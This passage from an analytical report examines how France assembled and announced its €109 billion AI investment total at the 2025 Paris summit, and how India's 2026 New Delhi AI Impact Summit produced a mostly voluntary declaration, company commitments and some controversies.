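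More capable models may have changed Macron's mind about the risks. The American order also confirmed what he had said for years about depending on the United States, so he could take up safety without giving up his argument for French and European AI. The G7 Research Group (2026), based at the University of Toronto, found that digital subjects made up a smaller share of the commitments at Evian than the previous year's 47 per cent, but judged them stronger in substance. Macron called the summit "a major event" at his closing press conference (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026).

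OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg that the Paris summit had "fundamentally changed the conversation in Europe". His company had an obvious interest in a conversation that was less about regulation. Macron's French opponents mostly attacked him for relying on foreigners, not for neglecting safety, and two of them used his own language of sovereignty against him. In the Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, the record of a question to the government, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori of the right-wing National Rally said Macron was at the Grand Palais begging the Emiratis and the Canadians for €109 billion. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon called for the "decolonization of technology" from American influence.

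The National Rally did not oppose the data centres themselves and supported measures to speed up their construction. Resistance came more from people near the planned sites, who worried about water, housing and electricity. Bloomberg calculated that SoftBank's three sites in northern France would together need nearly twice the output of the country's most modern nuclear plant. Given that demand, Macron's slogan "plug, baby, plug" seems optimistic about the power supply.

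Polls gave little sign that AI had restored support for Macron's political camp. By June 2026 they suggested that the National Rally would probably reach the second round of the 2027 presidential election, and Macron had no clear successor. Polls about the presidency can't show what voters thought of the Paris summit, since unemployment and public debt were also rising. The consultancy EY ranked France first in Europe for the number of foreign investment projects in 2025, but France had held that position every year since 2019, so its lead predated the summit.

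On 3 December 2026, Macron was still asking for more public and private money for AI, and he warned companies not to replace their junior employees with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

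## The €109 billion announced in Paris

A headline total is the combined value of separate investment pledges, which a government announces as one figure. Officials decide which companies to ask, which kinds of promise to count, how many years to cover, and whether to let anyone outside the government check the result. They rarely publish these decisions, but enough of the individual pledges behind Macron's €109 billion are public to break down the total.

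French officials had plenty of practice at announcing investment totals, having published one for each Choose France, the annual meeting for foreign investors that Macron has held since 2018. According to the press kit for the 2025 meeting, France Diplomatie's *8e édition du Sommet Choose France* (2025), a state agency called Business France helps companies from first contact to completion, and the companies announce their projects at the meeting. The agency that supports the investors therefore also helps to bring in the pledges, and both the agency and the investors want an impressive announcement.

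In its brochure for the AI summit, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), Business France offered investors a tax rebate and lower grid fees for heavy users of electricity. Macron wrote in the foreword that the summit would be an opportunity to "highlight historic levels of public and private investments".

### What France counted

Reuters' *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* lists some of the pledges behind the total. The reporter, Gabriel Stargardter, attributed the details to the Élysée and the companies.

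| Investor | Amount | What the pledge was in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | A ceiling in an agreement between the two governments |
| Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager | €20 billion | A plan |
| Fluidstack, an AI cloud company | €10 billion | A memorandum of understanding, for a first phase |
| Digital Realty, a data-centre owner | Up to €6 billion | A ceiling |
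| Apollo, an American investment firm | $5 billion (about €4.8 billion) | A first tranche of funding for energy projects related to AI |
| Amazon | Over €1.2 billion, within a €6 billion programme | A pledge from May 2024 |
| Equinix, a data-centre company | €630 million | Part of a €750 million pledge |
| Mistral | None given | A plan for a large supercomputer |

The first two entries come to as much as €70 billion, or 64 per cent of the total. SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) put the Emirati contribution at €30 billion to €50 billion. Officials probably used the higher figure. If so, the lower one would have reduced the total to €89 billion.

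The amounts in the table add up to between €93 billion and €97 billion, depending on how much of Amazon's programme counts. The rest of the €109 billion presumably came from Mistral and companies that Reuters did not list.

None of the three largest pledges was backed by a contract or an investment decision. A memorandum of understanding usually records only that the parties intend to work together. According to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*, Fluidstack had "strong interest" from its financial partners, which falls short of secured funding.

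Amazon had made its pledge at the previous year's Choose France meeting, but according to France Diplomatie's press kit, the €109 billion came on top of the €7 billion that companies had pledged there for AI and data centres. Either the press kit is wrong, or Amazon's pledge was not in the total and the Élysée and Amazon supplied it to Reuters anyway. The sum is small, but nobody outside the government can tell which is true without the full list.

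The total also had no end date, only "the coming years". Fluidstack expected to be operating in 2026, while Amazon's programme runs until 2031. Without a common deadline, it is hard to show that the total is behind schedule.

Officials' descriptions of the €109 billion varied too. In his speech at the Grand Palais, Macron said the summit had "confirmed" the investments. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, told the Assemblée nationale shortly afterwards, accurately, that France had announced them. By May, officials were using a more accurate term in the press kit, "intentions d'investissement" (investment intentions).

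### What became of the pledges

The Emirati pledge has led to a real project. Macron personally negotiated the agreement with the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, according to Bloomberg. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX announced a data-centre campus near Paris with Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and Bpifrance, a French public investment bank. They planned for the campus to reach 1.4 gigawatts by 2030 and hoped to open the first part, costing €8.5 billion, in 2028.

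In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the project's planned capacity had just doubled to 3 gigawatts. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* reported that MGX and Bpifrance were also about to choose a second site, worth about €7.5 billion. The second site and the first part of the campus total €16 billion, about a third of the €50 billion ceiling.

Nachez's *Choose France 2026* (2026) cited a newspaper report that the campus, at Fouju in Seine-et-Marne, was under construction. Environmental groups have brought six legal challenges against it, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Le Monde article. The summary still put Fouju at up to 1.4 gigawatts in November, so the 3 gigawatts may well include the second site.

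Fluidstack's pledge to build a data centre at Bosquel, in northern France, was on the Reuters list and made up about 9 per cent of the €109 billion. Two ministers signed the memorandum, and Macron said the agreement "embodies my ambition", as AIwire (2025) reported. In March 2026 the company withdrew after winning larger contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement with Anthropic, according to TheEnergyMag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). It also left a second French project, which involved Mistral.

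Local authorities reopened the site to bidders, and in June a larger investor, SoftBank, included Bosquel in the first phase of its French plans. Bosquel still had the promise of a fast connection to the electricity grid, which is scarcer than pledges of investment. The site has now counted towards two headline totals, once through Fluidstack and once through SoftBank.

In May 2025 Brookfield named its first site, near Cambrai in northern France, and expected to start work there in 2026. It planned at least 300 megawatts and hoped to reach 1 gigawatt, which would take its spending there to more than €10 billion. In June 2026 it raised its overall plan for France from €20 billion to €30 billion and added a site at Escaudain.

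Digital Realty moved faster on its smaller pledge. By May 2025 the company had started building a €300 million data centre in Marseille and had a building permit for a €2 billion campus at Dugny, near Paris. It already had data centres in both areas, so it might well have built these without a summit.

The government has published a tally of sites but not of money. On 13 January 2026 the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, told a parliamentary committee that 75 per cent of the summit's twelve main projects had already secured their sites (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff, ministre déléguée chargée de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Seventeen days later her ministry was more cautious, writing that more than 75 per cent of 13 investors had secured a site or were in the process of doing so (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, *Rencontres des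 Centres de données*, 2026). The 13 included companies that had made their announcements at Choose France.

The ministry had identified 63 suitable sites, and investors had secured 26 of them. Developers wanted a total of 28.6 gigawatts of electrical power, but only 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. The ministry gave no figures for building permits or for money spent. It also said that its five sites with the fastest grid connections, including Bosquel, all had an investor or were about to get one. Fluidstack's withdrawal became public seven weeks later.

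### The Choose France totals of 2025 and 2026

Some of the €109 billion was announced again three months later, at Choose France 2025. According to the press kit, €20.8 billion of that event's record €40.8 billion total came from three investments that followed up promises made at the AI summit. These were €10 billion from Brookfield, €8.5 billion for the MGX campus and €2.3 billion from Digital Realty. Adding the February and May totals together therefore counts this €20.8 billion twice.

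The government could have claimed a record without counting those three investments again. The 2025 meeting would still have raised €20 billion, compared with €15 billion the year before.

The press kit also has a map of earlier announcements, under a heading about concrete results for the French economy. The map includes GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker whose planned investment never progressed despite substantial public subsidies, according to Bloomberg. The cumulative total for Choose France counts announced investments, and the government apparently does not subtract those that fail.

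In June 2026 the government announced €93 billion from 71 projects, more than the €87 billion from all eight previous meetings combined, according to The Paypers (2026). SoftBank accounted for about half. It promised €45 billion for three sites with a combined capacity of 3.1 gigawatts by 2031, and said the sum could rise to €75 billion. Nachez called the €45 billion a firm contractual commitment and the rest a mix of conditional ceilings and plans. Even that commitment is uncertain, because Bloomberg questioned whether SoftBank could finance all its AI commitments worldwide.

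Officials seem to have calculated the €93 billion more cautiously than Nachez implied by describing it as the sum of the most optimistic scenarios. The pledges listed by Reuters come to about €88 billion if SoftBank is counted at €45 billion and Brookfield at only the €10 billion it had added since 2025, which leaves €5 billion for the other 55 projects. Counting SoftBank at €75 billion would bring the listed pledges alone to more than €118 billion. France therefore seems to have left out the largest maximum, SoftBank's €75 billion, and the largest repeated pledge, Brookfield's earlier one, although some of the smaller entries were still maximums.

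Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gave a higher total for AI and data centres alone than the government had given for all industries, and counted SoftBank's pledge at €75 billion. Chang also reported warnings from officials and investors that grid constraints and administrative approvals could delay the projects.

The pledges are hard to compare even when they are equally firm. SoftBank's €45 billion is about €15 billion per gigawatt. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, promised more than €8 billion for 240 megawatts, or over €33 billion per gigawatt. The difference may come from the chips, which cost more than the buildings around them. *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025) puts the price of a gigawatt with Nvidia's latest chips at $40 billion to $50 billion.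 At that price, the whole €109 billion would pay for less than 3 gigawatts.

Old projects made up much more of the total at the newer French edition of Choose France. On 23 November 2026 the government announced 273 projects worth €42.5 billion. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported that only 81 of them were new, worth €14.9 billion, or 35 per cent of the total.

### The audit court and the public share of the money

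Nobody audits the €109 billion, most of which was investment that private companies might make. Public spending on AI is subject to independent audit by the Cour des comptes, France's audit court, whose report *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) examined Macron's national AI strategy.

The court found that the state had allocated €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By the end of June 2025 the state had used only 35 per cent of this, because most schemes had started slowly. The court thought the strategy had neglected the spread of AI beyond specialists. Support for companies that wanted to adopt AI was very modest, and education and training were still behind.

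It did, however, credit the strategy with progress in research and generative AI, and it called the Paris summit a success that had confirmed France's place in international discussions.

The court's figures also provide a check on the government's own claims. Business France said in its summit brochure that more than €2.5 billion "has been invested" in AI since 2018. The court counted €1.3 billion for the years to 2022, and adding 35 per cent of the later allocation, about €0.4 billion, brings the total to €1.7 billion by mid-2025. The brochure's figure is close to what the state had set aside and well above what it had used. If officials blur that difference for public money, which an auditor can check, there is good reason to be careful with their totals for private money.

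In July 2026 a right-wing opposition MP used the audit against the government. In a written question to the AI minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin (2026) contrasted the €109 billion with the court's finding that the state had done little or nothing about several priorities, including training.

The contrast is less damaging than it looks, because the words Valentin quoted are about public policy from 2018 to 2022. They are not evidence of whether companies will keep promises they made in 2025. He also attributed to the court a finding that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant until March 2026, which can't have come from a report published in November 2025. He asked the minister for a target-by-target account of the strategy. An account of the €109 billion, which he did not request, would have been more useful.

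### The EU's €200 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the Paris summit to announce an even larger total. She launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI across the EU, though that wording means much of the money could come from other investors. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the most definite part was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

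InvestAI's first public money was to come from existing EU programmes, so at least some of it was not new. The Commission expected €10 billion of support for smaller computing centres to attract more than ten times as much private investment. A multiplier that large lets a government announce a very large total from a fairly modest budget. Nobody in particular has promised most of InvestAI's €200 billion, whereas the French total started from named companies, which can be asked later whether they have built their data centres.

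The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, soon added the €109 billion for France to the €200 billion for the EU and described the total of more than €300 billion as "investis" (invested). Since France is in the EU, the same data centre could count towards both figures. Most of the French money was also spending that investors had only said they might make.

### Coordination or publicity

The best argument for announcing a headline total is that it can help investors coordinate. A data-centre developer needs land, electricity, finance and customers, and each party may hesitate until the others have committed. By announcing a large total, the government signals to all of them that it is serious and that other companies are coming.

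Such an announcement can also put pressure on officials to remove obstacles. Doan and colleagues wrote at the time of the summit that setting up a data centre in France took at least five years because of paperwork and delays in connecting to the grid. They thought France needed to invest €250 billion to €300 billion by 2030, so they considered €109 billion too little.

The government did act to speed up grid connections. In May 2025 the energy regulator approved a "fast track" for very large users, with connections by 2028 or 2029. The state reserves electrical capacity at a suitable site before there is a developer. Whoever gets the land then signs a contract with RTE, the grid operator, and provides financial guarantees. The first four sites included Fouju, Bosquel and Escaudain, which MGX, SoftBank and Brookfield have since chosen. This is good evidence that public effort made some of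 the pledges easier to carry out, and it also explains how the Bosquel project could continue without Fluidstack.

The summit had less effect on the bill to speed up permits for large data centres. The government had introduced it in April 2024, ten months before the summit, and parliament was still considering it in May 2025.

A public number should also make officials easier to hold to account, though this one has done so only partly. Almost a year after the summit, Le Hénanff brought the investors together and published a progress report, which she might not have done if the promise had been less famous. But her ministry measured progress in sites and gigawatts, so the public still can't compare the €109 billion with what companies have spent.

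Critics see the totals mainly as publicity. Institut Thomas More (2025), another think tank, judged Macron's record on digital policy since 2017 to be disappointing and accompanied by sustained communication. The repeated pledges support this view, as does the habit of announcing a bigger total before anyone has accounted for the previous one.

Data centres employ few people once they are open, which weakens the publicity if it was meant for voters. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) cited a count of €67 billion in French data-centre investment in 2025 for 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. SoftBank expects its first €45 billion to create 900 permanent jobs. A factory a fraction of that size would give a local politician more to claim credit for. The totals make more sense as a message to investors and other governments.

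SoftBank's pledge also raises doubts about whether France needed an AI summit to attract this money. According to The Paypers, the deal reportedly began when Macron met the company's chief executive in Tokyo during a state visit in April 2026, and the two sides finished it in time for Choose France, an investors' meeting that already took place every year. The Paris summit may have helped by making France better known as a place for AI. But the country's largest AI pledge came through ordinary diplomacy and the annual meeting, neither of which took time away from international talks on AI.

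## India 2026: the New Delhi summit and leadership of the Global South

Narendra Modi's government hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Modi presented India as the first host from the Global South, a loose political term for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. He had co-chaired the Paris summit with Macron and could see there how a host uses an AI summit to promote its own country.

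Modi had more reason to care about voters than the earlier hosts did. Sunak was heading for defeat, and neither Yoon nor Macron could stand again. Modi could run again because India does not limit a prime minister's terms, and the next general election was not due until 2029. His party had lost its majority in 2024 and relied on allies to govern. A success abroad would also help him after a period of friction with the United States over India's purchases of Russian oil.

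Indians had heard Modi's message before. In 2023 India chaired the G20, the club of large economies, under the Sanskrit phrase "Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam" (the world is one family). Modi used that year to present India as the voice of the developing world, and the G20 admitted the African Union as a permanent member at the summit he hosted. His government also made the G20 a national event by holding more than 200 meetings in about 60 Indian cities. The AI summit's declaration repeats the Sanskrit phrase, and the summit was again designed for a large Indian audience.

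*The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the summit, described each meeting in the series as a tussle between the ambitions of the host and those of the AI industry. In New Delhi those ambitions largely aligned, because Modi wanted famous executives and their money, and the companies wanted Indian customers. Anthropic, for example, announced its first Indian office and said India had become its second-largest market (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

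### A summit for the Indian public

The Bletchley Park summit had been small and by invitation only. India added an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, opened it to the public, and extended it by a day because so many people came. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000. *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026), a consultancy's briefing for business, gives more than 500,000, and *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026) gives about 300,000. The figures may differ because some count visits and others count visitors, who could come on more than one day. Even the lowest figure makes the New Delhi summit by far the largest of the four.

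The reported number of countries also varied, sometimes with the audience. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* cited an official figure of 118. Modi told delegates that more than 100 countries were present, and three days later told a rally that more than 80 were.

In his opening speech on 19 February, Modi called the summit a matter of pride for the entire Global South, according to the transcript on PMIndia, the prime minister's website. He presented his vision for AI as five principles whose initials spell MANAV, a Hindi word for human: moral systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty over data, accessible AI, and valid, lawful AI. He divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it, and said, "India sees fortune in AI." Sunak had spent much of his main speech in 2023 on fears about AI.

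Modi also used the speech to promote Indian technology. He said three Indian companies had launched AI models during the week and invited his listeners to "Design and Develop in India." One of the three was probably Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that introduced a large model supporting 22 Indian languages. Modi tried on the company's smart glasses at the exhibition.

Ordinary visitors and students could pledge to use AI responsibly. In the 24 hours from 16 to 17 February, 250,946 people did so, against an original target of 5,000, and the government won a Guinness World Record. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported the record alongside the diplomatic results and described the nationwide campaign behind it. *Scaling the summit*, a wry account in Shaastra, the magazine of the engineering university IIT Madras, listed the record ahead of the $210 billion that two Indian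 conglomerates had pledged. The record has no bearing on how anyone builds or governs AI, but the pledge gave a quarter of a million people a small part in the summit, which none of the earlier hosts had tried to do.

### From 88 endorsers to 92

The number of endorsers kept rising for weeks after the summit closed. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, first reported 85 countries. On 21 February the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Six days later DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) gave 89, and the government magazine gave 91 in its issue for the second half of March. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, of which 90 are countries and the other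 two are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

The 92 endorsers include both countries and organisations, so the total is easy to misread. One essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues counted all 92 as countries and then added the EU and the UN agency. The EU's endorsement also adds little, because all 27 of its members are listed separately.

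Governments could endorse the declaration late because its wording was almost settled before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. It differs from the final version only in small corrections. The draft had a blank for the number of countries, and the final version gives no number, so the Indian government could keep adding names without changing the text. Journalists had expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday. Since the wording barely changed, officials may have spent the extra time collecting endorsements.

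Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, many more than endorsed the Paris statement, and this time they included the United States and Britain, but the text committed them to less.

### Seven themes, and no mention of safety

The organisers arranged the declaration around seven themes, which they called chakras, after the energy centres in Indian tradition. Each theme has at least one initiative, and every initiative is voluntary.

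| Theme | Initiative | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for wider access to basic AI resources | "take note" of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI projects that other countries could copy | "take note" of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | "recognize the development" of it |
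| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI | "take note" of it |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note" of its development |
| Skills | Principles for retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development | "take note" of them |
| Energy and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a handbook on infrastructure | "recognize" that the principles would guide them, and "take note" of the handbook |

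The verbs matter because diplomats choose them carefully. At the United Nations, "taking note" of something expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The signatories at Bletchley Park had used stronger verbs, "affirmed" and "welcomed". Governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration mostly acknowledged that India and its partners had set up some projects.

The New Delhi declaration drops the words "safety" and "risk". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul one and 6 in the Paris statement. The New Delhi endorsers recognise the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary, industry-led measures, but they don't name any dangers.

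While preparing for the summit, India set up a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing systems in developing countries. In the declaration, the heading became "Secure and Trusted AI" and the project became the "Trusted AI Commons". The milder wording suited the US government, whose representative told the summit that the US rejected global governance of AI.

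Modi raised four ideas at the summit that are not in the declaration. In his opening speech, he called for global standards to label AI-generated content and for AI that is safe for children. In PMIndia's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also proposed a trusted global framework for data and transparent "glass box" safety rules. His negotiators had settled the declaration's wording more than a week before he spoke. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of outcomes, includes a separate document on AI and child safety, but the declaration's 92 endorsers did not have to take a position on it.

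The declaration therefore uses much of Modi's vocabulary, including Sanskrit mottoes and chakras, but contains very little of what he asked for in his speech. Mayhew would have called the speech position taking. If Modi had wanted labelling rules badly enough to bargain for them, the time to ask was during drafting, when the request might have led some countries not to sign.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people at the summit discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". He complained that these subjects never reached the official outcome. Some policymakers told her the summit continued what Paris had begun and often felt more like a trade fair than diplomacy.

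This is good evidence for the hollowing-out claim, though India could answer it much as the French organisers did. Singh and colleagues wrote that the summit established the spread of AI to poor and remote users as a legitimate subject for cooperation, one that should not wait until safety questions were settled. As in Paris, that is a good reason to add the subject but not to drop safety, the subject the series began with.

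### What developing countries could use

The Global AI Impact Commons, probably the most practical of the initiatives, is a public library of projects in fields such as farming, health and education that have already had measurable results. Each entry follows the same format, so officials in other countries can see what the project achieved and what money, staff and technology it required. Singh and colleagues gave the example of Adalat AI, whose tools Indian courtrooms use to reduce their backlogs. It requires modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition, so courts in Africa are now trying it.

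A ministry with a small budget could save time and money with such a library, since many AI projects never get beyond a pilot. But Singh and colleagues warned that without constant upkeep, a permanent institution and stable funding, the Commons would become an unreliable archive. They also suggested adding failed projects. These would be at least as useful as successes to a foreign official deciding what to buy, but a government that wants to show off its successes may be reluctant to include them.

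The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI deals with the harder problem of access to computing power, data and models. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, about a quarter of the number that had taken note of it in the declaration. Nolan reported that the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and she thought the declaration had avoided the issue.

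The declaration included no funding for any of the seven initiatives. The Paris summit, by contrast, had produced Current AI, a foundation with funding. In his opening remarks in New Delhi, António Guterres, who heads the United Nations, proposed raising $3 billion for a worldwide AI fund. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, which The Asia Group described as an existing commitment. The US State Department announced a $200 million programme to supply affordable smartphones with AI in Asia and the Pacific, one of the few offers of equipment to other developing countries that week.

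India gained much more from the summit than its guests did, though there is nothing improper in that. Its government planned to add at least 20,000 advanced chips to the 38,000 it already offered to Indian users at low cost, and ministers spoke of more than $200 billion of investment in the country. Countries such as Mozambique and Nepal, which both endorsed the declaration, received some useful documents but no additional computing power.

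Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, for safety research suited to developing countries. The network fits India's message well, and it could help correct an imbalance, since rich countries run most of the institutes that test advanced models.

### What the AI companies promised

As in Seoul, the most specific promises came from companies. Thirteen developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, Gnani AI and BharatGen, which has government support. According to The Asia Group, they promised two things:

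- By the next summit, they would publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and the economy.
- They would improve the way they test their systems in different languages, cultures and local settings.

The companies are to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. As in Seoul, they face no penalty if they don't report.

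The first promise required little of the largest companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots. It may matter more to smaller developers, and to governments that want to compare systems, provided the companies publish figures in a similar form.

The promise on languages is better evidence that the host made a difference. Developers have mostly tested their models in English, and a model that is reliable in English may give worse answers, or miss a dangerous request, in Hindi or Swahili. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called the commitment the first of its kind but noted that it isn't binding. They credited it to years of research and advocacy by specialists. India, with 22 official languages, was well placed to take up their cause.

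Companies also had commercial reasons to agree, because a model that works badly in Indian languages is hard to sell in India. Anthropic was already developing local tests with Indian partners, including Adalat AI. The promise still has value because it is one of the few summit results in which the interests of the host, the companies and users in other developing countries coincided. It also gives modest support to the political-will claim.

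Vaishnaw said the pledges put India at the forefront of an approach to AI governance led by the Global South, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who has long warned about AI, was more reserved, telling Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

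Unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi commitments contain nothing about dangerous models. They also include no request for the companies to account for their promises in Seoul.

### Which countries India could claim to lead

About half of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration belong to the Global South, depending on how one classifies Central Asia and the Gulf states. They include Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and nearly all of India's neighbours, but not Pakistan.

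India's claim to lead the Global South is weakest in Africa. Only 12 of the continent's 54 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, were not among them. The African Union's commission had endorsed the Paris statement, but the union is not on the New Delhi list. Modi had counted the union's admission to the G20 among his main achievements in 2023. Absence from the list does not necessarily mean disagreement, since some governments may not have attended or replied.

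Leaders of developing countries attended the summit. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil stood beside Modi in the group photograph, and Modi held separate meetings with the leaders of Bhutan, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, as well as those of Spain, Croatia and Greece. But the most widely circulated pictures showed Modi with American executives. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Nolan that anyone who saw only the photographs would think the summit was about Silicon Valley's impact on India. He said that away from the cameras he had seen "real hunger" among countries and companies for open AI suited to their own cultures.

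China endorsed the declaration but had little presence at the summit. DGA Group contrasted this with the more visible American and allied delegations and took it as a sign of growing competition over AI. Chinese New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit, which may partly explain the low turnout. But India chose the dates, and it would have picked another week if it had badly wanted a large Chinese delegation.

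On 20 February, at the same event, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI equipment less dependent on China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Vaishnaw signed in the presence of the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, and a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, as ThePrint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.

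India was left out when Pax Silica began in December 2025, and Indian commentators worried that it had missed its chance. Gor did not say until January that India would be invited. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had not expected it to join so quickly. He explained the timing by arguing that the group is mainly about artificial intelligence, which its founding declaration mentions seven times, while it mentions semiconductors once. The summit probably helped too, since both governments wanted something to sign while senior American officials were in Delhi.

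India had solid reasons to join Pax Silica. Indian AI developers depend on chips from Nvidia and Google. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries that would need licences for the most advanced chips, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. Pax Silica offers trusted partners access to American technology, so far without licences.

Joining Pax Silica is harder to reconcile with leading the Global South. Singh and colleagues described India as the steward of a "third way" between the major AI powers, but within a day of the leaders' session its government had joined Pax Silica, which one of those powers had organised against the other. Most of the countries India claimed to speak for are not members. Bhandari noted that some people see the group as a club whose members could restrict the supply of chips to everyone else. That would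 leave other countries with the kind of dependence the summit's charter was supposed to reduce.

India has only partly joined the American side. The Asia Group read the decision as hedging, because India also has minerals agreements with Argentina, Chile and Zambia outside the group. Bhandari expected India to keep avoiding any crippling dependence on the United States. India can fairly claim to have put the concerns of developing countries on the agenda, but when it had something concrete to negotiate that week, it pursued its own interests.

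### Crowds, queues and a Chinese robot dog

The summit was impressively large, which also made it hard to run. Delegates struggled through gridlocked streets. Bloomberg reported that a security lockdown before one of Modi's visits had left some of them stranded without food or water. On 19 February the organisers closed the venue to the public for his speech, which annoyed people who had registered for that day. An entrepreneur from Bengaluru complained that someone had stolen his company's devices from its stand inside the high-security zone. The police later recovered them.

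A robot dog caused much more embarrassment. Neha Singh, a communications professor at the private Galgotias University near Delhi, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university's centre of excellence had developed the machine, which it called Orion. Internet users soon recognised it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree sells from $1,600. Two government officials told the Associated Press that the university had been ordered to take down its stand (Fortune, 2026). The university apologised and said its representative had been "ill-informed".

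One exhibitor's false claim reflected on the government because the state broadcaster had carried it and Vaishnaw had shared a video of the robot, then deleted it. Newslaundry's *From Orion to TJ* (2026) blamed much of the Indian media for repeating the story without checking it. The episode was particularly awkward because Modi's message was that India now makes its own technology, and because Indian politicians are sensitive about dependence on China.

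Rahul Gandhi, leader of the opposition in the lower house of parliament, called the summit a "disorganised PR spectacle" and complained of "Indian data up for sale, Chinese products showcased", NDTV reported. His party, Congress, said the government had made India a laughing stock and accused Modi of "causing irreparable damage" to the country's image. Officials replied that they could not encourage misinformation, according to the fact-checking site Alt News (2026).

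Executives were photographed joining hands on stage in what NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* described as an intended show of unity with Modi, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not hold each other's hands.

### The protest that helped Modi

On 20 February members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of Gandhi's party, got into an exhibition hall and took off their shirts. They held up T-shirts with pictures of Modi and Donald Trump and shouted slogans against Modi and his trade deal with the United States. The police arrested four of them that day, according to ThePrint's *Youth Congress shirtless at AI summit* (2026). The Week's *How shirtless protest at AI summit puts Youth Congress back in spotlight* (2026) reported that the police later arrested the organisation's president, Uday Bhanu Chib. The police also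 investigated whether there had been a wider conspiracy.

Modi's party, the BJP, called the protest anti-national, and its youth wing demonstrated against Congress in cities from Jammu to Bengaluru. The Tribune reported that some other opposition politicians also criticised Congress, including Mayawati, the leader of the Bahujan Samaj Party.

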